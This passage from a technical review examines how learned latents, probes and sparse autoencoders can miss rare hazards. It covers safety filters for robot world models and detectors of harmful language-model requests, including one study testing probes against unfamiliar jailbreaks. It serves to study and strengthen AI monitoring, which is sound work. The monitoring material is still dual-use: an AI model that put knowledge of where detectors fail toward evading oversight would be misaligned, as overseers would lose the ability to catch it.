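The kind of part each latent represented, such as a method or a result, accounted for 99.61% of the variance in the latents, and the paper it came from accounted for only 0.39%. If all methods share one latent and all results share another, a predictor can solve the training problem perfectly using only the kind of part that is hidden. This is possible because the training target is itself a learned latent, and the loss doesn't require it to differ between papers.

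Effective rank can miss this because it uses standard deviations instead of variances, which gives low-variance directions much more influence. If 2 of 128 directions share 99.61% of the variance equally and the other 126 share the rest, the effective rank is still about 15. The model's predictions were more revealing, with an effective rank of only 1.9. Rabby and Auer recommend checking whether the effective rank of the predictions is at or below the number of categories.

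A robot's latent could fail in the same way if it encoded which aisle the robot is in but not whether a crate blocks that aisle. The latents would still be widely spread, and a probe for the aisle would still succeed.

The researchers restored the missing information by subtracting each kind's average from the target and using a contrastive loss, which trains the model to distinguish the right part from wrong ones. The model then recovered 14.377 of 14.379 bits. With only the loss changed back to squared error, it recovered 0.307 bits, even though the training loss fell to about 10⁻²⁵. The study is a clear example of the failure but poor evidence of how often it happens, because it covers a single collection of papers and its version of Graph-JEPA scored 0.686 on a standard benchmark where the original scored 0.874.

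### Good control with inaccurate predictions

Task success can hide a loss too, because a controller may not need what the world model has lost, or may compensate for it. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, measure prediction separately from reward. They encode a starting observation, predict the latent several steps ahead using the recorded actions, and compare the prediction with the encoding of the actual later observation. The $R^2$ of this comparison, called the latent rollout consistency, is 100% for exact predictions and 0% for predictions no better than the average latent.

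One of their tasks was to swing a pole upright by moving a cart. One version of TD-MPC2, a world model trained partly to predict rewards, received single camera images and the true velocities, while another received the full physical state. Their rewards were almost the same, at 865 and 878, but the first version's consistency over 30 steps was 5.0%, compared with 83.4% for the second. The researchers suggest that the learned policy may compensate for errors in the latent predictions.

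High consistency isn't enough either, because a collapsed latent is easy to predict. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider therefore also use probes to check how much of the physical state the latent contains. But the consistency score weights each latent coordinate by its variance, so a coordinate that records only a rare hazard would hardly affect the score. They studied three kinds of world model on three simple tasks and present the results as counterexamples, not as a general rule.

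### Measuring overlap

Mootz and colleagues use the overlap to compare latents by how well they separate safe actions from hazards. Two recorded images practically never have exactly the same latent, because even small differences between them change it. The researchers therefore group the latents into 100 clusters and the actions into 9 bins, which makes 900 cells. The overlap is the share of safe transitions whose cell also contains a hazard. (A transition is a recorded action together with its starting state and outcome.)

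For a filter that makes one decision per cell, the overlap is the smallest share of safe transitions it can refuse while accepting no recorded hazard. Let cell $j$ contain $a_j$ safe transitions and $b_j$ hazards. The filter has to refuse every cell with $b_j > 0$, and it refuses the safe transitions in those cells along with the hazards. So

$$\text{share of safe transitions refused} \;\geq\; \frac{\sum_{j:\,b_j>0} a_j}{\sum_j a_j} = \text{overlap}.$$

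A filter that refuses exactly those cells reaches this minimum.

Suppose the warehouse robot has recorded 100 safe actions and 20 hazards, and its encoder keeps track of whether a crate blocks the aisle.

| Cell | Safe actions | Hazards | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive forward, clear aisle | 40 | 0 | Accept |
| Drive forward, blocked aisle | 2 | 20 | Refuse |
| Turn, clear aisle | 30 | 0 | Accept |
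| Turn, blocked aisle | 28 | 0 | Accept |

The overlap is 2%. If the encoder omits the crate, the first two cells merge into one with 42 safe actions and 20 hazards, and the overlap rises to 42%. The filter then has to block every attempt to drive forward.

The overlap depends heavily on the number of cells. It is 100% with a single cell and zero with a cell for every transition, so overlaps are comparable only when the number of cells is the same. One wrong label can also change the overlap a lot. If the robot's data included one safe turn in a clear aisle wrongly labelled as a hazard, the overlap would rise from 2% to about 31%.

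Rare hazards have the opposite effect, so a low overlap is reassuring only if the data contain plenty of hazards. The maze data that Mootz and colleagues used contained 96,000 training transitions, and about 17% of all recorded transitions were hazards. If only ten had been hazards, they would have occupied at most ten of the 900 cells. With equally full cells, the overlap would then be about 1% even for a latent that contained no information about the hazards.

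### Moving only the obstacle

The paired-scene test doesn't depend on how often a hazard occurs. Mootz and colleagues drew 600 pairs of maze scenes at random from 1,794 candidates. In each pair, the same action is hazardous in one scene and safe in the other.

A filter separates a pair if it refuses the action in the hazardous scene and accepts it in the safe one. Since the scenes differ only in the block, a filter can't do this unless the latent carries some information about the block. Always refusing or always accepting separates no pairs, so neither caution nor a favourable mix of easy cases can raise the score. The test requires a simulator or a scene that someone can rearrange.

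### Three places to use safety labels

Mootz and colleagues used both tests to compare three designs. In the first, the world model trains without safety labels, and a classifier then learns to predict hazards from the planner's latent. In the second, the world model also trains to predict the safety labels, and the planner and the filter share its latent. In the third, the planner keeps the original world model, and a separate encoder trained only on safety information produces a latent for the filter.

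The same kind of small classifier was trained on each latent. Conformal calibration then set each classifier's threshold so that the resulting filter should accept at most 2% of hazards.

| Measurement | Planner's latent | Jointly trained latent | Separate encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 0.96–0.97 | 0.94–0.96 | 0.44–0.46 |
| Scene pairs in one cell | 100% | 98% | 9% |
| Scene pairs separated | 0% | 10% | 86% |
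| Safe actions refused | 30% | 32% | 16% |
| All hazards accepted | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Block hazards accepted | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |

The separate encoder also had the lowest overlap when the number of clusters was 50 or 200 instead of 100, although the values changed. With 200 clusters, its overlap was 0.37, compared with 0.84 to 0.86 for the planner's latent.

All three filters came close to the 2% target, but the one on the planner's latent accepted 15.3% of the hazards that the block caused. The target covers all hazards together and, judging by these figures, the block caused no more than about an eighth of them. The rest came from the maze walls, which never move, so the ball's position and velocity are enough to predict those hazards. A filter can therefore meet an overall safety target while missing a much larger share of one uncommon kind of hazard.

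The planner's latent came from the world model of Toso and colleagues, which is trained with endpoint inverse dynamics. No action in the maze can move the obstacle, so learning to reconstruct actions did not make the encoder keep it. The encoder also received the ball's position and velocity directly, so the model could probably predict the next latent and reconstruct most actions with little information from the images.

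It is less clear why adding the labels to the world model helped so little. Moving the block changed the jointly trained latent by about 1% of the typical distance between unrelated hazard scenes, compared with 88% for the separate encoder. But the separate encoder was a convolutional network and the world model's encoder was a transformer, so the two differed in architecture as well as training objective. The researchers report only one weight for the label objective and one training run of the shared model, and a larger weight might have worked better. In the earlier cart-and-pole experiment, an extra objective was enough to make small encoders keep the cart's position.

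The refusal rates depend on the classifier as well as the latent. A classifier of the same kind refused 26% of safe actions when given the full physical state, including the block's position, compared with 16% for the separate encoder. The full state contains everything needed to predict the outcome, so the separate encoder's advantage probably comes partly from making the information easier for a small classifier to use.

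The researchers then ran the planner with each filter in 150 episodes. The second column counts only the 109 episodes in which the block didn't cut the ball off from its goal.

| Filter | Goals reached | Wall contacts | Block contacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 37% | 11% |
| Full physical state | 74% | 3% | 0% |
| Planner's latent | 39% | 1% | 3% |
| Jointly trained latent | 32% | 0% | 1% |
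| Separate encoder | 72% | 6% | 1% |

The separate encoder is clearly the most useful of the three designs here. It let the planner reach as many goals as it did without a filter, but it allowed more wall contacts than the other two. Part of the reason may be that the other two filters stopped the ball short of its goal in 61% and 68% of the 109 episodes, and a stopped ball can't hit a wall.

The 2% target doesn't apply to these runs, because the researchers calibrated the filters on random actions and a planner chooses different actions. All the results come from one maze and one world model.

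### How many rare cases are enough?

If nobody can stage scene pairs, the obvious alternative is a probe on recorded data. When hazards are rare, the probe's recall (the share of hazards it detects) is more informative than its accuracy, but the recall estimate is very uncertain if the data include only a few hazards.

Suppose a probe detects 20 hazards out of 20. If its true recall is $r$, the probability of this result is $r^{20}$. The exact two-sided 95% interval excludes values of $r$ that make this probability less than 2.5%, so by the formula in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013), its lower end is

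$$0.025^{1/20} \approx 0.83.$$

The result is therefore compatible with a probe that misses one hazard in six. The usual normal approximation would give an interval from 100% to 100%, because its estimated error is zero when every trial succeeds. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against that approximation for test sets with fewer than a few hundred examples.

Raising the lower bound to 99% takes 368 detections without a miss. If the hazard appears in one image in a thousand, collecting that many examples would take about 368,000 images. The examples also have to be independent, because twenty consecutive frames of the same crate provide little more evidence than one. For this reason, Mootz and colleagues used only one hazard from each recorded episode to calibrate their filters.

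Training the probe also uses up hazard examples. A linear probe on a 192-number latent can fit any labels for up to 193 examples, unless the latents line up in an unusual way. A perfect score on 20 hazard images and 100 safe images it was trained on is therefore no evidence that the representation kept the hazard. Researchers have to divide the few recorded hazards between training and testing, preferably by episode so that nearly identical frames don't end up in both.

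### Readable but unused

A reliable probe shows that a feature is readable from a latent, but a planner or filter may not use that feature. In *The Objective Decides*, Liao and Cao (2026) trained a network to predict a pendulum's next state. A linear probe recovered the pendulum's energy almost perfectly from the network's internal activations. They then replaced the activations' component along the probe's direction with its value from a different state and let the network finish its prediction. The output barely changed, and the changes had almost no correlation with the difference in energy (−0.01).

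This result isn't very surprising, because the pendulum's angle and velocity determine its next state, so the network doesn't have to compute energy separately. Overwriting one direction also underestimates how much a network uses a feature if the network stores copies of it elsewhere, as Liao and Cao acknowledge. But *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) reports similar evidence from models that solve puzzles. Many features of Sudoku and maze problems were readable, yet removing the directions that encoded them often had no more effect than removing random ones.

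Better probe results don't guarantee better planning. *LeWorldModel* (2026) reports that, on a simple navigation task, its model matched or beat a rival on every probe but planned less successfully. The paper attributes the weaker planning to the dynamics model or the planning procedure rather than to information missing from the representation.

A researcher could test whether a planner uses a crate's presence by editing the part of the latent that encodes the crate and checking whether the planned route changes. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) requires such an edit to change the model's whole predicted future in the intended way, not just an immediate readout, and to have an effect distinguishable from that of a random edit.

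Paired scenes can test whether the filter uses information about a hazard. This requires no editing of the representation, because the test measures the filter's decision instead of a probe's output. Running the complete robot on both scenes would also test the planner and the backup action, but only for hazards that someone has thought to stage.

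## Do sparse autoencoders recover rare concepts from large models?

Unlike a probe or a paired-scene test, a sparse autoencoder produces a list of candidate concepts without anyone naming them first. Researchers train it on a large model's activations, the internal vectors the model computes while processing text or images. The autoencoder approximates each vector as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Ideally, each entry stands for one recognizable concept, so people can search the dictionary for dangerous concepts they hadn't thought to test for. But the training loss is again an average over the data, which puts rare concepts at a disadvantage.

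### What an entry for a rare concept is worth

Let $x$ be the activation vector for one token (a word or part of a word). The autoencoder gives each entry $i$ a strength $f_i \geq 0$ and rebuilds the vector as $\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i d_i$, where $d_i$ is the entry's direction, with length 1, and $b$ is a constant. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained such dictionaries on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's mid-sized language model. Their loss was

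$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i\Big].$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second term penalizes each active entry in proportion to its strength, which pushes most strengths to zero. The dictionaries had up to 34 million entries, but on average fewer than 300 were active on each token.

Suppose a concept appears in a fraction $p$ of tokens and adds a vector of length $a$ to the activations each time, and no existing entry captures any of it. Leaving it out costs $a^2$ per appearance. With an entry of its own, the cost is $(a-f)^2 + \lambda f$, which is lowest at $f = a - \lambda/2$. The entry therefore lowers the average loss by

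$$p\left(a - \frac{\lambda}{2}\right)^2,$$

provided $a$ is greater than $\lambda/2$. A weaker concept isn't worth an entry at any frequency.

Templeton and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 5. With $a = 12.5$, an entry lowers the loss by 100 each time the concept appears, but if that happens once in a billion tokens, the average reduction is only 0.0000001. If an entry that draws a finer distinction within a common topic applies to one token in 10,000 and lowers the loss by 1 each time, its average reduction is a thousand times as large. A dictionary of limited size should therefore split common concepts into finer ones before it adds very rare ones.

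Templeton and colleagues observed such splitting. One entry for San Francisco in their smallest dictionary became two in the next and eleven in the largest. Larger dictionaries also added entries for new concepts, including a group about earthquakes that had no counterpart in the smallest dictionary.

### Frequency and dictionary size in the 2024 study

To measure how rare a concept could be and still get an entry, the same researchers took 100 to 200 names from each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They ran each name through the model and picked out the five most active entries. The model described what activates each entry, and a person judged whether any description specifically matched the name. The researchers compared the results with how often each name appeared in text similar to the training data.

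In all three dictionaries, a name had a 50% chance of getting its own entry when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live entries. An entry counted as live if it was active at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens.

| Dictionary size | Dead entries | Live entries | Frequency for an even chance of an entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2% | 1 million | slightly below 1 in 1 million |
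| 4 million | 35% | 2.7 million | slightly below 1 in 2.7 million |
| 34 million | 65% | 12 million | slightly below 1 in 12 million |

By this rule, an autoencoder would need a dictionary with about a billion live entries to recover a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. If training also requires some fixed number of examples of each concept, the training data must grow in proportion to the concept's rarity.

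The pattern was consistent across categories, but it is weak evidence about hazards because it comes from unambiguous single-word names, and a concept such as deception has no single word whose frequency can be counted. The billion-entry figure is also an extrapolation far beyond the largest dictionary tested. The count of live entries is doubtful for very rare concepts too, because an entry that responds to one token in a billion has a 99% chance of never being active in a sample of 10 million tokens, and would then be counted as dead.

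### Choosing the training data

Later work found that a dictionary can gain rare concepts without growing to a billion entries if its training data contain more examples of them. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) reports that even the largest Sonnet dictionary had few entries specific to biological weapons. Its most relevant entries concerned materials for making dangerous or illegal things in general, such as bombs and drugs. After the team added synthetic texts about biological weapons to the autoencoder's training data, the entry that best predicted harmful biology prompts responded specifically to text about modifying pathogens.

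The language model stayed the same, so its activations must already have distinguished these topics, and the first dictionary had failed to capture the distinction. The team presents the result as preliminary and gives no figures for how much detection improved.

Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, developed this idea into a method called specialised sparse autoencoders:

1. Start with a small sample of text from the domain of interest.
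2. Search a large general corpus for similar passages.
3. Continue training an existing general-purpose autoencoder on those passages.

For physics, the researchers expanded a sample of 9,200 tokens to 13.9 million. Searching by meaning worked better than searching by keywords, especially on physics text in a different format from the sample. To measure coverage, they counted the tokens that ranked among the ten most strongly promoted in the model's output by at least one dictionary entry. The specialised dictionary covered more of the rare physics tokens than one trained further on the full corpus. This is indirect evidence, because an entry that promotes a rare word doesn't necessarily detect the concept behind it.

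They also tried a tilted loss, which emphasises the worst-reconstructed examples:

$$\frac{1}{t}\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N e^{tL_i}\right),$$

where $L_i$ is the ordinary loss on example $i$. Values of $t$ near zero give the ordinary average, and very large ones give the maximum. If 999 tokens have a loss of 1 and one has a loss of 10, that one token gets 0.1% of the weight in an ordinary average and 89% at $t = 1$. In a small test on children's stories, tilting lowered the largest errors on rare tokens and raised the average error slightly.

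Tilting can't replace searching for relevant text, because a batch of 4,096 tokens has only about a 1 in 244,000 chance of containing a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. Like expectile PCA, tilting also gives extra weight to anything else that is hard to reconstruct.

The clearest numbers come from a classifier that learned to tell professors from nurses using short biographies of only male professors and female nurses, so it relied heavily on gender. The researchers then switched off dictionary entries that carried gender information and tested the classifier on all four combinations of gender and profession. The table shows its accuracy on the worst of the four groups, which was 24.4% before any editing.

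| Dictionary and procedure | Standard autoencoder | Specialised autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Full size, entries switched off | 76.0% | 88.5% |
| Full size, classifier then retrained | 89.0% | 89.5% |
| One-eighth size, entries switched off | 48.6% | 78.8% |
| One-eighth size, classifier then retrained | 57.1% | 88.5% |

The specialised dictionary helped a lot when the standard one was too small. At full size, retraining the classifier removed almost all of its advantage. Gender is a common concept in text, so this experiment shows the value of training on relevant data more than an ability to recover rare concepts. Muhamed and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on a representative starting sample, so someone has to know roughly what to look for.

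### Comparing entries with human annotations

In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (June 2026) checked sparse autoencoder dictionaries against concepts that people had labelled in photographs. They trained autoencoders with 128 to 4,096 entries on the outputs of two image models, CLIP and DINOv2. For each labelled concept, such as a striped breast on a bird, they looked for up to three entries that together were active on the images with that label. Larger dictionaries produce more matches by chance, so the team subtracted the score of an untrained autoencoder.

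With CLIP, every type of autoencoder scored well below linear probes trained on the original image vectors. On bird photographs, two of the four types matched the labels best with dictionaries of only 256 or 512 entries. Their reconstruction error on new bird images also rose as the dictionary grew, which suggests overfitting. This doesn't contradict the 2024 finding, because these dictionaries were thousands of times smaller and were trained on far less data.

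The researchers also made pairs of images that differed in a single attribute, like the paired maze scenes, and checked whether the matched entries switched on or off with that attribute. For one type of autoencoder on CLIP's bird images, the entries' match with human labels kept improving up to 2,048 entries, but their response to the changed attribute peaked early and then fell sharply. So some entries in the larger dictionaries that appeared to match a concept were probably responding to something that merely occurs alongside it.

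Very few birds in the dataset have purple underparts, and the matched entries clearly failed to capture them. None of the four images that most strongly activated those entries showed a bird with purple underparts. For orange upperparts, three of the top four images showed birds with orange underparts, so those entries had captured the colour but not its location.

Klotz and colleagues attribute the failure on purple underparts to their rarity. That is plausible, but the evidence comes from one concept in one dictionary of 256 entries, and they didn't test whether more purple birds would fix the problem. Their probe score is averaged over all attributes, so it doesn't show whether CLIP's own vectors distinguished purple underparts.

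### Simple probes and harmful requests

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared linear probes and sparse autoencoders more directly by training detectors for harmful user requests on the activations of the language model Gemma 2 9B. They tested the detectors on new datasets, with unfamiliar jailbreaks (wording designed to get around a model's safeguards) and with harmless requests that looked harmful. A linear probe on the full activations was nearly perfect. A detector that used a single entry from the autoencoder's dictionary couldn't fit the training data. One that used about 20 entries fitted it well but did distinctly worse on the new datasets. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

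Probes have worked on at least one other model. *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) reports that linear probes detected harmful intent with an area under the ROC curve above 0.9, using activations from before the model began its answer.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, ran a broader comparison on 113 classification tasks. They gave an imaginary practitioner five ordinary methods, then added probes on dictionary entries as another option, and let validation data choose the best method for each task. The extra option gave no meaningful average improvement, even with as few as two training examples or with only 5% of examples in one class. (A class that is rare in the probe's data may still be common in the text that trained the dictionary, so these tasks don't directly test concepts that the dictionary seldom saw.)

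*Position* (2025) argues that such negative results concern known concepts, and that sparse autoencoders are more useful for discovering unknown ones. The autoencoders did help Smith and colleagues discover formatting differences between their harmful and harmless examples, which a probe could have used as a shortcut. But a difference between two datasets is common in the data by construction, while a very rare unknown hazard is unlikely to have a dictionary entry to discover.

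### Telling a missing concept from a missing entry

When a sparse autoencoder's dictionary has no entry for a concept, either the large model never encoded the concept or the dictionary missed it. A probe trained on the model's original activations can often distinguish these cases, because it bypasses the dictionary. A second probe, trained on the reconstructed activations, helps show where the concept was lost.

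| Probe on original activations | Probe on rebuilt activations | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Fails | The model encodes the concept and the dictionary loses it |
| Succeeds | Succeeds | The information survives, possibly spread over several entries |
| Fails | Fails | The model may lack the concept, or both probes may have missed it |

In the harmful-request study, the probe on rebuilt activations did significantly worse on the new datasets than the probe on the original activations, so the dictionary had probably discarded relevant information. Smith and colleagues also suggest that the model may have no single concept of harmful intent, in which case the successful probe combines many related concepts. A monitor could use such a combination just as effectively as a single concept.

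Probes have an advantage with rare concepts because their training data don't have to reflect how often a concept occurs in ordinary text. If a concept appears once per billion tokens, an autoencoder would have to process about 100 billion tokens of ordinary text to get 100 examples of it. A researcher training a probe can write those 100 examples. The examples and the comparison texts need to share the same style, or the probe may learn to detect the style instead of the concept.

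A failed probe is harder to interpret. It may have failed because there were too few examples, because the concept is encoded nonlinearly, or because it was applied to the wrong token. Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, found that reliable evidence for a concept is often concentrated in a few tokens. When they used a multimodal Llama model to detect labelled objects in photographs, the F1 score was 0.36 using only the last token, 0.67 using the average over all tokens, and 0.83 using the most strongly activated tokens. Averaging over a long document could easily hide a rare concept that is mentioned only once.

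A missing entry is weaker evidence still. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found entries for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary. Suppose someone is 90% confident that a model encodes a concept and then finds no entry for it. If 40% of encoded concepts lack an entry, as with the boroughs, that confidence should fall to 78%. If 95% lack one, which is plausible for concepts far below the frequency threshold, it should fall only to 89.5%. (The boroughs are an imperfect guide, because the dictionary covered a single layer and the model may store some of those names elsewhere.)

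A combination of broader entries can also identify a concept. Templeton and colleagues give the example of New York City, which a model could specify with one entry for large cities that aren't capitals and another for places in New York state. Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026) report in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* that autoencoders that differ only in their random starting weights learn partly different entries. Combining several of them reconstructed activations better than one large autoencoder with the same total number of entries. A concept missing from one autoencoder may therefore appear in another trained on the same activations.
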